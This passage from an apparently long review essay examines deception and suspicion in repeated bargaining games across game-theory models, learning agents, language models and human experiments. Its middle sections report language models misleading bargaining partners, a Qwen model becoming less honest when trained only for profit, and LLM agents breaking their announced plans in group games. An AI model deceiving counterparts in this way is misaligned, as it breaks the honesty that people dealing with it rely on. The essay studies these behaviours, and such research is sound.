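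In repeated pricing, however, that protection is worth very little. A buyer with a value of 0.8 could announce that it will never pay more than 0.05 and keep its word. Ahmadi and colleagues would count this as non-deceptive, and a no-swap-regret seller would learn to charge about 0.05. The deception bonus is close to zero, but the strategic regret is still about 0.75 per round. The two measures differ because strategic regret compares the buyer's behaviour with its hidden value, while the deception bonus compares it only with what the buyer could have achieved by announcing its strategy. To recover the 0.75, the seller has to doubt that the refusals mean the buyer's value is low, and it can profit from that doubt only if the buyer is less patient than the seller.

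## What trained agents and language models do

The deceptive sender in the ultimatum game plans with an exact model of the receiver, and even Sane and colleagues' trained agents had a built-in way of estimating what observers believed. Other agents have learned to mislead without either aid. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis and colleagues trained agents to divide items by exchanging messages. Some agents feigned interest in items they did not value so they could later give them up as a concession.

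### Learning to exaggerate

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulated two learners in a standard cheap-talk game. The sender sees a number, called the state, which is equally likely to be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. It then sends one of six messages, which have no meaning at the start. The receiver sees only the message and picks an action from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The payoffs are:

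- receiver: −(action − state)²
- sender: −(action − state − *b*)²

The receiver wants its action to match the state, while the sender wants the action to be higher by *b*, its bias.

The sender keeps an estimate of what each message earns in each state, and the receiver keeps an estimate of what each action earns after each message. After every round, each learner updates the estimate for the choice it just made:

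new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

Both agents choose actions by the softmax rule, with a temperature that falls towards zero. Neither stores anything about the other, so neither has beliefs about the other's beliefs.

Suppose the bias is 0.2 and each message has come to stand for one state. When the state is 0.4, the sender scores −0.04 with the honest message and 0 with the message for 0.6, so it learns to exaggerate. This misleads the receiver for a while, but the receiver now scores lower when it chooses 0.6 after that message, so it learns to choose a lower action and the exaggeration stops working.

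Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias, and most ended in a Nash equilibrium. The messages revealed the state exactly only when the bias was almost zero, and they revealed less as the bias grew. At a bias of 0.175, for example, the most informative equilibrium separates only the two lowest states from the four higher ones. The receiver then chooses 0.1 or 0.7, each of which is right on average. The sender's messages are vague, but they don't give the receiver a false belief. Above a bias of 0.3, the messages carry no information in any equilibrium.

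The agents came closer to lasting deception when low states were more common than high ones. The receiver then sometimes earned less than it would have by ignoring the messages, and the sender earned more. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation, but suspect this happened because the receiver had several equally good actions to choose from.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) paired a learning sender with a receiver that always knows the sender's current policy and makes the best reply to it. With 21 states and a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, the sender never settled on a policy. When the state was low, it kept learning to send the message for a higher state, and the receiver immediately adjusted. Eventually the sender used the lowest message only when experimenting at random. The receiver then no longer linked that message with low states, so the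 sender began using it for states nearer the middle, and the cycle continued.

The sender exaggerates constantly but never fools this receiver. Both earn more than in the game's best equilibrium, because the changing messages still reveal a lot. A receiver that learned more slowly might believe each new exaggeration, but Calvano and colleagues left that case to later work.

They also found that a sender can learn to exaggerate even when it has no bias. Because the sender occasionally tries out random messages, the receiver treats every message with some caution and chooses an action closer to the middle. The sender can then get the action they both want only by overstating the state, so exaggeration alone isn't evidence of a conflict of interest. The loss is small, since the players still got at least 98 per cent of the available benefit.

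### When messages mean nothing

Training can also fail to produce any communication, an outcome that game theorists call babbling and that is easy to confuse with deception. Condorelli and Furlan describe earlier machine-learning results for agents with conflicting interests as mostly negative. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the reinforcement-learning counterpart of babbling as a channel that the agents ignore. A sender's messages may look misleading to an observer, but they can't deceive a receiver that ignores them.

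Mutual information, which Alon and colleagues used to measure how much a buyer reveals, doesn't fully separate these cases. Calvano and colleagues give the example of a sender that uses one message for the lowest and highest states and another for the states in between. The messages contain information about the state, but the receiver's best action after either one is 0.5, the same as if it had received no message.

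A more direct test is to remove the messages and see whether the partner behaves differently. If it does, the messages were influencing it, though not necessarily by deceiving it.

### Checking messages against actions

A trained deceiver can do more lasting harm if its victims have stopped learning. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) studies a team of agents that share information while trying to cover as much of a grid as possible. Earlier work had shown that a self-interested agent with access to the team's channel can learn to send messages that impair the team. Piazza and Behzadan trained a cooperative team of five for 6 million steps, then held the team's policy fixed while they trained a self-interested agent for another 6 million. The team therefore could not learn to discount the new agent's messages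 the way the receiver does in Condorelli and Furlan's game.

The defence uses a simple form of theory of mind. Each agent reports what it observes, and its teammates work out what they would do in that situation. They then compare the value of that action with the value of the action the agent took. A large gap counts against the agent. Trust starts at its maximum and rises or falls with the agent's record, and teammates can ignore messages from an agent they don't trust.

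In a test with one self-interested agent and three cooperative ones, the team covered about as much of the grid with the theory-of-mind defence as with a message filter that needed separate training. The filter stopped working once the team had retrained and changed its messages. The theory-of-mind defence needs no separate training, but each agent must know how a cooperative teammate would value every action, which is easy when all the teammates share one policy.

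That knowledge is missing in bargaining. A sender with a threshold of 0.5 behaves differently from one with a threshold of 0.1 even if both are honest, so there is no single honest policy to compare a sender with. The defence would also miss a deceiver whose actions fit its false reports. Like the detector in ℵ-IPOMDP, the defence works only if the deceiver eventually has to act inconsistently with what it pretends to be in order to profit.

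### Language models in ultimatum games

Language models can bargain without training in the particular game. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, had pairs of them split $10. The proposer could make up to five offers, and the game ended when the responder accepted one. If the responder refused all five, both got nothing. Refusing any of the first four offers therefore lost no money in itself, unlike a refusal in the iterated ultimatum game.

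The researchers told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless, and its partner couldn't see which. They also prompted some agents to reason step by step, or to think about their own beliefs, desires and intentions, their partner's, or both. The study covered 2,700 games with six models released in 2024 or early 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

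Yadav and colleagues measured how far the agents' offers and decisions were from what the researchers expected of people with the same outlook. For example, they expected a greedy proposer to ask for at least 70 per cent. Agents with theory-of-mind prompts came closer to these norms than agents that only reasoned step by step. But when the researchers refitted their statistical model to allow for similarities between games, most effects of the reasoning method disappeared, while the effects of the assigned personality largely remained.

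The personalities are hidden types, but the study doesn't measure whether the responders identified them. Yadav and colleagues chose a simple game partly to exclude deception, so their results can't show whether prompts about the other agent's mind make a model more suspicious.

### Bargaining with private prices

A closer test gives each side a reservation price, the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. For up to six rounds, the buyer and seller each submitted a price and a written message at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The buyer's reservation price was always above the seller's, so a deal was always possible.

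In some games both sides knew both reservation prices, while in others one or both knew only their own price and the range the other's came from. Another model, GPT-5.2, scored each conversation from 0 to 4 for honesty and for credulity. For honesty, 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true statements, and 2 means withholding information without lying. For credulity, 2 means evaluating the other side's claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use words such as "lying" and "believing" metaphorically.

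The table shows the games in which one side knew both prices. The shares are percentages of the gap between the two reservation prices.

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share | Honesty of informed seller / buyer | Credulity of uninformed buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70 | 68 | 1.09 / 1.02 | 2.58 / 2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69 | 64 | 1.04 / 1.01 | 2.28 / 2.61 |
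| GPT-5.2 | 66 | 62 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 2.25 / 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 67 | 1.13 / 1.26 | 2.31 / 2.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58 | 64 | 1.25 / 1.23 | 2.48 / 2.69 |

The informed agents regularly misled their partners. In one game, a Sonnet seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. But with every model, the side that knew less got the better deal, the opposite of what game theory predicts.

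For example, a rice seller will accept no less than $1.80, but the buyer knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10. The buyer opens near $1.20, which the seller cannot accept, but the low offer pulls the final price down. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's limit in about two thirds of games, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of games in which both sides knew both limits. Informed agents made less extreme opening offers and conceded more, although they could have used their knowledge to hold out.

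The credulity scores suggest that the uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, because they were somewhat inclined to believe partners that were misleading them. But their prices suggest they were too suspicious, because they bargained as if the other side could concede far more, and they profited from doing so. A model can thus sound trusting while giving its partner's claims little weight in its offers.

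The scores also depend on which model judges them. A second model, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments almost identically for honesty but gave different absolute scores. When neither side knew the other's limit, GPT-5.2 rated most agents as slightly sceptical, while GLM 5.2 rated the sellers as slightly trusting. In the only human check, one of the researchers reviewed 20 games.

Even a reliable credulity score wouldn't show whether an agent's trust was justified. That requires comparing the agent with one that updates its beliefs correctly. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) sets up this comparison in a persuasion game, with a preregistered study of how purchases change with the amount of deception, relative to a Bayesian buyer's. It measures cooperation, though, which is only indirect evidence of trust.

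In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' games, the same model always played both sides. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament in which five leading models played one another as buyer and seller in 15,000 negotiations. The most successful model opened far above its cost as a seller and then conceded gradually. It got the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals. Models that conceded quickly did badly on both measures as buyers. The results show that an agent can hide its limit behind a tough opening offer without losing deals, though the study didn't measure honesty.

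### Training a bargainer for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to bargain. Its reward was its share of the gains from a deal, or zero if there was no deal, with no term for honesty. They trained it as a buyer or as a seller against an unchanged copy of itself, using two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and CISPO. The table shows the changes in games like those used for training, where the trained side knew both reservation prices. A price change of 1 equals the whole gap between those prices.

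| Trained side | Method | Change in price | Change in honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

Each trained agent got better prices and became less honest. The seller trained with CISPO sold at an average price slightly above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. The seller's deal rate also fell by 28 percentage points. The training used goods costing under $10, but the shifts in price and honesty also appeared with goods costing up to $10,000.

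Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran games without messages to test whether the agents had learned to mislead or just to make tougher offers. The trained buyer's price advantage fell from 0.22 to 0.01, which is good evidence that it had learned to influence sellers through language. Its lower honesty score suggests that it did so partly by misleading them. The trained seller still got higher prices without messages, but it closed only 2.5 per cent of deals, compared with 63 per cent with messages. Its higher prices came mainly from aggressive offers, though its messages seem to have made buyers more likely to accept them.

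Training also changed how credulous the agents were. Trained sellers became 0.26 to 0.65 points less credulous, while trained buyers became about 0.11 points more credulous in games where neither side knew the other's limit. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, the sellers in these games became 0.24 to 0.43 points less honest. The buyers should have trusted them less, but became about 0.15 points more credulous. The two sides also closed fewer deals than before and so earned less in total.

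Training on reward can make an agent bargain less hard. Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a leading model then restored the number of deals but lost some of the extra share. They attribute the loss to a reward that didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. Such a reward gives an agent an incentive to agree too readily, whether or not it believes its opponent.

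Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Their agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so none could build a reputation or learn to distrust a particular partner.

### Broken announcements in repeated games

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language model agents play the same game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced in turn what it would do, and chose its action after hearing all the announcements. It then gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5, which it saw again when planning the next round. The experiment covered 126 combinations of games and models and produced about 126,000 observations.

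These games involve no bargaining and no hidden types. Everyone knows the payoffs, so an agent can mislead the others only about what it will do. The table shows how often, in per cent, agents broke their announcements when all five used the same model.

| Game | Conflict | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Diners split the bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish | 97 | 27 | 98 |
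| El Farol bar | Going out is fun only if fewer than half go | 49 | 37 | 99 |
| Tragedy of the commons | Catching too many fish in total leaves everyone with nothing | 74 | 54 | 10 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Everyone loses unless someone volunteers | 29 | 62 | 66 |
| Public goods | Contributions help the group but cost the contributor | 26 | 20 | 88 |
| Weakest link | The reward depends on the lowest effort in the group | 15 | 0 | 25 |

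The lowest rate was 0 per cent, for Claude in the weakest-link game, where all five agents announced the maximum effort and made it. The highest was 98.6 per cent, for Llama in the bar game.

A broken announcement isn't necessarily deception. In the diner's dilemma, everyone earns 3 if all five order the cheap dish and 2 if all five order the expensive one. The GPT agents usually announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned almost 3, so their broken announcements harmed nobody.

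The GPT agents may not have deceived one another for long either. Their average trust score in this game was 1.2, where 1 means certainty that the other agent will defect or lie. An announcement that nobody believes can't create a false belief, so the result is closer to babbling than to deception.

In the conditions where agents broke their announcements most often, more than 90 per cent of the breaches were already in the agent's private plan. Shi and colleagues call this premeditation, but they acknowledge that the plans are model output and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The prompts also told agents to maximise their outcome, and the planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would announce. The agent then saw its plan again before acting, which probably made it more likely to follow the plan.

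### How trust scores moved

Agents' trust often changed in line with behaviour. In the public goods game, Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round and 8 per cent in the last. Over the same period, their average trust score rose from 1.0 to 4.2 and their payoffs rose from 5.0 to about 6.1.

The GPT agents in the same game also became honest, breaking 97 per cent of announcements at first and only 5 per cent at the end. Their trust score averaged just 2.1 over the game, but this may not show excessive suspicion, because the scale doesn't separate lying from defecting. By the later rounds the GPT agents were earning about 5, the payoff when nobody contributes, so they were mostly announcing truthfully that they would give little or nothing. A low score is reasonable if it means that the agents expected the others not to cooperate, but not if it means that they expected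 them to lie.

In other groups, the trust scores did reflect honesty. When GPT and Claude agents played the diner's dilemma together, both began by promising to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully saying they would order the expensive dish. Trust rose from about 1.3 to 4, although every agent kept ordering the expensive dish and earning 2.

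Distrust can also be useless if an agent doesn't act on it. In the bar game, Llama agents repeatedly said they would go, then stayed at home. They gave one another an average trust score of 1.1, so they should have expected the bar to be empty. The payoff for going would have been 10, compared with 0 for staying at home, but the payoffs imply that an agent went only once in 1,000 decisions.

GPT-4, an older model, responded more drastically in a 2023 study by Akata and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues cite. After a single negative interaction, it defected in every later round. Like the permanent refusal in ℵ-IPOMDP, this policy lowers payoffs whenever the partner defected by mistake.

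### When different models meet

Shi and colleagues also tested groups in which one or two agents used a different model from the rest. In the diner's dilemma, a lone Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 a round among four GPT agents, which averaged 2.37. Among Claude agents, which averaged 2.62, it earned 0.02. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as binding, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. When the other agents promise to order the cheap dish, Llama orders it and then helps pay for the expensive meals they order instead. Consistent with this, the lone Llama agent did worse when it announced last, after receiving everyone else's promises. Its payoff fell to 0.23 with GPT agents and −0.10 with Claude agents.

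The payoffs also show that Llama wasn't completely trusting. If the others always ordered the expensive dish, the lone Llama agent must have ordered the cheap one in about 30% of rounds with GPT agents and about half the rounds with Claude agents. In all-Llama groups, agents almost always ordered the cheap dish, even though the others had announced the expensive one. Llama may therefore generally tend to cooperate, and only partly stop when others take advantage of it.

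Another result fits neither explanation. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llama agents averaged 4.38 and the GPT agents about 1.5. An agent that orders the cheap dish can earn at most 3, so the Llama agents must often have ordered the expensive one while GPT agents ordered the cheap one. But when two Llama agents joined three Claude agents, the Llama agents did much worse than the Claude agents. The gaps were much smaller in most of the other games.

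How models behave in groups of their own kind therefore doesn't predict which model will exploit another, and Shi and colleagues recommend testing the actual combination before using it. Their results may not apply to newer models. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in bargaining, but used the even newer Claude Fable 5 only to judge conversations.

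## Suspicion in people who bargain repeatedly

People lack the simulated agents' exact models of one another, but some deceive in a similar way to the depth-1 sender. In *Neural signatures of strategic types in a two-person bargaining game*, Bhatt, Lohrenz and colleagues (2010) found that some buyers misled sellers by imitating more honest buyers. *Distinct contributions of the amygdala and parahippocampal gyrus to suspicion* (2012) examined how far sellers believed buyers in the same game.

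### Suggesting a price

The game lasts 60 rounds. In each round, the buyer privately learns the value *v* of an imaginary object, a whole number from 1 to 10, and suggests a price to the seller. The seller then sets the actual price *p*. If *p* is no higher than *v*, the sale goes ahead, the buyer earns *v* − *p*, and the seller earns *p*. Otherwise both earn nothing. *The Functional Architecture of the Brain Underlies Strategic Deception in Impression Management*, a later analysis of the game, covers 76 participants. They got no feedback between rounds, so a seller never found out whether a suggestion was honest or whether the object had sold.

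Bhatt (2007), in *Three papers in neuroeconomics*, works out what self-interested players should do in a single round. The buyer always wants a lower price, so its suggestion should have nothing to do with the value. The seller should ignore the suggestion and charge 5 or 6, either of which earns an average of 3. At a fixed price of 5, four sales in ten fail, and the two players together earn an average of 4.5 a round instead of the 5.5 they could have shared.

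In an early version of the experiment, where players swapped roles every five rounds, Bhatt found that buyers' suggestions instead revealed part of the value, as if the two sides' interests were somewhat aligned. Other experiments of this type had also found that buyers reveal more than the theory predicts and that sellers take notice.

### Honest buyers and their imitators

Bhatt and colleagues sorted buyers into three types by how the prices they suggested varied with the object's value to them. "Incrementalists" suggested higher prices for more valuable objects. "Conservatives" suggested prices that revealed little about the value. "Strategists" suggested high prices when the object was worth little to them and low prices when it was worth a lot.

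The strategists' high suggestions make their low ones believable. A buyer who suggests a price of 1 or 2 every time soon looks dishonest, because the chance of values that low coming up ten times in a row is about 1 in 10 million. But if an honest buyer always suggests the object's value, *v*, and a strategist always suggests 11 − *v*, both will suggest each number equally often, so a seller who sees only the suggestions can't tell them apart. The strategist also loses little by making high suggestions, since a buyer has little to gain from an object worth 1 or 2.

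The table gives average earnings per round in this simplified case for a seller who charges whatever the buyer suggests and for one who always charges 5.

| Seller | Honest buyer: seller's / buyer's earnings | Strategist: seller's / buyer's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Charges the suggested price | 5.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 2.5 |
| Always charges 5 | 3.0 / 1.5 | 3.0 / 1.5 |

The trusting seller does better than the sceptical one unless more than about 62 per cent of buyers are strategists. In practice, honest buyers would probably suggest less than the full value, so a seller would have to mark up their suggestions to do this well.

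Bhatt explains the strategists' behaviour with a cognitive hierarchy model. The simplest buyers suggest a fixed fraction α of the value, rounded down but never below 1. The seller doesn't know α and infers it from the suggestions. If the first suggestion is 1, the value could be anything, and the seller's best price in the model is 4. But if the buyer suggested 8 in the previous round, α must be at least 0.8. A suggestion of 1 then means the value is 1 or 2, so the seller charges no more than 2.

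A more sophisticated buyer exploits this inference. If sellers remember every suggestion, the buyer can suggest 10 once and 1 in every later round. If they remember only the previous round, the buyer has to keep renewing its credibility, and it loses least by doing so when the value is low. The strategists' pattern fits the second case. It resembles the depth-1 sender's generous opening, except that the buyer spreads the cost of appearing credible over several rounds.

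### How much weight sellers gave to suggestions

A seller's suspicion shows in how little weight the seller gives to the buyer's suggestions. *Distinct contributions of the amygdala and parahippocampal gyrus to suspicion* uses a cognitive hierarchy model to separate baseline suspicion, which comes from the situation, from suspicion that the buyer's behaviour arouses. The two correspond roughly to a simulated receiver's prior and its updates.

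Without feedback, the seller can't reliably tell from the buyer's behaviour whether the buyer is deceiving it. A buyer who keeps suggesting low prices arouses suspicion, while a strategist who mixes its suggestions does not, although the strategist misleads the seller more. Ignoring the suggestions protects the seller from a strategist, but a seller who knew it faced the strategist in the example would do better to charge 10 after a suggestion of 1.

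The two sources of suspicion also involved different brain regions. Activity in the amygdala varied with baseline suspicion, and activity in the parahippocampal gyrus, which is involved in memory, varied with the uncertainty that the buyer's suggestions created. Bhatt and colleagues also found that the most deceptive buyers showed different activity in two areas at the front of the brain while deceiving. An earlier experiment by Bhatt had linked suspicion to the anterior cingulate cortex instead. Its design was different, but the change of region is a reason not to treat activity in any of these areas as a measure of suspicion. The behavioural results are more useful for testing the simulations.

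### Spotting a lie face to face

The sellers in that game had a record of suggestions but no conversation with the buyer. In *How private is private information?*, Belot and van de Ven (2016) tested the opposite with 310 students in Amsterdam. Each seller drew a red or black card, kept it hidden, and had ten seconds to make a recommendation to the buyer in person. In half of the rounds, the buyer then had 90 seconds to ask questions before choosing a colour. Both players knew that the buyer earned €20 if the chosen colour matched the card and that the seller earned €20 if the buyer chose red.

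Buyers did slightly better than guessing, although in equilibrium the recommendation carries no information about the card and they should do no better. Among sellers who recommended red, those who had a red card were 12 percentage points more likely to persuade the buyer, which raised their expected earnings by 24 per cent. These figures imply that buyers followed about 62 per cent of the honest recommendations and 50 per cent of the dishonest ones. The gap was 19 points when buyers were in the top quarter for confidence.

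Belot and van de Ven found little evidence that questioning the seller helped, though they note that their sample may have been too small to detect an effect. Buyers met a new seller each round and learned no results until the end, so they couldn't use a seller's record or learn from their own mistakes.

People may miss cues that would help them. In an earlier experiment that Belot and van de Ven describe, senders' pupils dilated more when they told bigger lies, and receivers could have earned 16 to 21 per cent more by using this cue. In another, participants guessed whether people in a bargaining experiment had high or low bargaining costs. They did better than chance, but objective features such as the length of the negotiation could explain their success. This guessing task is closer to what the simulated receivers do, since they infer a hidden type from bargaining behaviour.

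Conversation can also make people too suspicious. In *Cynicism in negotiation*, Ert, Creary and Bazerman offered buyers deals that were worth accepting on average, though the buyers were unsure what the goods were worth. Most buyers accepted when the offer came from a computer, but significantly fewer did when a human seller talked to them. Refusing lowered their expected earnings, although some extra caution toward a human seller makes sense because a person has more reason than a computer to mislead a buyer.

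Some baseline suspicion may come from people's knowledge of themselves. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* describes an experiment in which 102 participants lied in 23 per cent of trials on average. About a third of them hardly ever lied, while a fifth lied at least half the time. Their suspicion of others depended on how unlikely a claim was and whether the other person had a motive to lie, but also on their own behaviour. The study links poor lie detection to relying too much on one's own behaviour and too little on the statistics. The simulated receivers make neither mistake, because they have no record of their own lying and use probabilities exactly.

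### Irritation in the trust game

A person may also stop cooperating out of anger, without believing that the partner is deceptive. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction*, by Andreas Hula and others, adds this possibility to the repeated trust game. Normally, a player plans using a model of the partner. If the partner treats the player worse than the model allows for, the player may become irritated and suddenly stop cooperating, whereas a player who only updated its beliefs might reduce its investments gradually.

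Partners have to allow for a player's irritability. A trustee who assumes that the investor will always respond calmly may keep slightly too much and lose all later investments. In the simulations, players who failed to model their partner's irritability lost a substantial amount of money. Under the same model, one subtype of player accounted for most breakdowns of trust, both in games played by healthy volunteers and in games played by psychiatric patients.

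Irritation resembles the alarm in ℵ-IPOMDP but has a narrower trigger. It follows only bad treatment, while the alarm can also respond to generosity.

### Two explanations of paranoia

Alon and colleagues (2024) propose testing over-mentalising in people. Participants would play the iterated ultimatum game several times, with at least 12 rounds per game, against computer partners with different depths of mentalising. The researchers would then fit models to the participants' choices to estimate how deeply they reasoned about each partner.

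Alon and colleagues expect most people to adjust to their partner. They predict that people high in trait paranoia, a general tendency to suspect others of meaning harm, will over-mentalise, or reason too deeply about simple partners. These people should also switch to deep reasoning sooner and take longer to give it up. Patients with persecutory delusions should make the same errors more often and more persistently. But both groups should do as well as anyone else with a sender that really is deceptive. This last prediction distinguishes over-mentalising from a general difficulty with the game.

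The later work on anomaly detection offers the rival explanation that a person may reason no more deeply than others but be too quick to sense that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues had already hinted at this in 2024, when they suggested that people can sense a plot without being able to work out what it is. They added that such a person might threaten to leave, or look for more information before doing anything drastic.

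The simulated receivers suggest how the two explanations would differ in practice. The table compares a depth-2 receiver with a depth-0 receiver that has an oversensitive alarm. Both have a threshold of 0.

| Sender | Reasons too deeply | Alarm too sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Plain threshold sender | Accepts low offers instead of pushing for more | Pushes for more, but may go on refusing once the offers are good |
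| Random sender | Refuses some low offers at first, then accepts everything | May suddenly start refusing everything, including high offers |
| Disguised depth-1 sender | Refuses 0.1 once and then accepts 0.4 | May refuse everything after a few low offers |
| Any sender that opens by offering the whole unit | Takes the sender to be random and accepts its offers | May refuse all later offers |

Surprisingly, the first row implies that if paranoid people behave like the depth-2 receiver, they should refuse fewer low offers from a plain threshold sender than other people do. If they refuse more, the strict version of the over-mentalising model is wrong. A looser version could still be right, because someone who considers several possible depths would recognise a threshold sender but might be slow to recognise a random one.

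A very generous opening offer would be an especially useful test because it would also distinguish the alarm from irritation. An irritable person has no reason to react badly to such an offer. If participants accept the whole unit and then refuse an offer of 0.5, the alarm is a more plausible explanation than irritation.

Telling participants that a lottery machine chooses the offers would also help distinguish over-mentalising from an oversensitive alarm. If they believe it, over-mentalising should disappear, because a lottery machine can't plan to deceive anyone. An oversensitive alarm might still go off, since even a real lottery sometimes produces a strange-looking run of numbers. Ert and colleagues found that acceptance dropped when the sellers were human. This shows that people's suspicion depends on who makes the offer, but it can't show whether they reasoned too deeply about the humans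 or were simply more alert.

A third possibility is that paranoid people hold rigid beliefs about their partners. Alon and colleagues cite earlier work with economic games that links paranoia and psychosis to beliefs that change slowly. The response to an offer of 0.8 after several low ones could distinguish this from over-mentalising. A depth-2 receiver would drop its suspicion at once, but a person with rigid beliefs would need several such offers.

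### Measuring depth in people

Refusals alone are weak evidence of what a person believes. Many people turn down low offers even in a single round, so a participant who refuses 0.1 may be bargaining, suspicious or just offended. Alon and colleagues gave their simulated agents no sense of fairness in order to isolate the effect of depth, and acknowledge that including it might change the results.

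*Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought* shows one way to deal with this. It uses data from 195 pairs playing a repeated trust game to estimate how much each player dislikes unequal splits and how deeply each player models the partner. The same could be done in the ultimatum game, but twelve yes-or-no replies reveal less than twelve choices of how much to invest, so each participant would probably have to play many games.

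Researchers could also ask participants what they believe. In the early version of the price-suggestion game, Bhatt asked sellers to guess the object's value and buyers to guess what the seller thought it was, and paid them for accuracy. Similar questions in the ultimatum game could show whether a participant who accepts a low offer thinks the sender is random, deceptive or unwilling to offer more. But the questions might encourage people to think more deeply about their partner than they otherwise would.

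The proposed range of partners also needs adjusting. Alon and colleagues list computer senders at every depth from −1 to 2, but senders in their model have only odd depths. A participant who always plays the receiver could therefore meet senders only at depths −1 and 1, which is enough for the comparisons in the table. To face partners at depths 0 and 2, the participant would have to make the offers.

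None of the human experiments described above used the ultimatum game in this way. The bargaining games show that some people deceive by building up credibility, and that suspicion depends on the situation and the partner's behaviour. A test of over-mentalising would have to compare how people respond to partners known to have different depths, and these games don't include that comparison.
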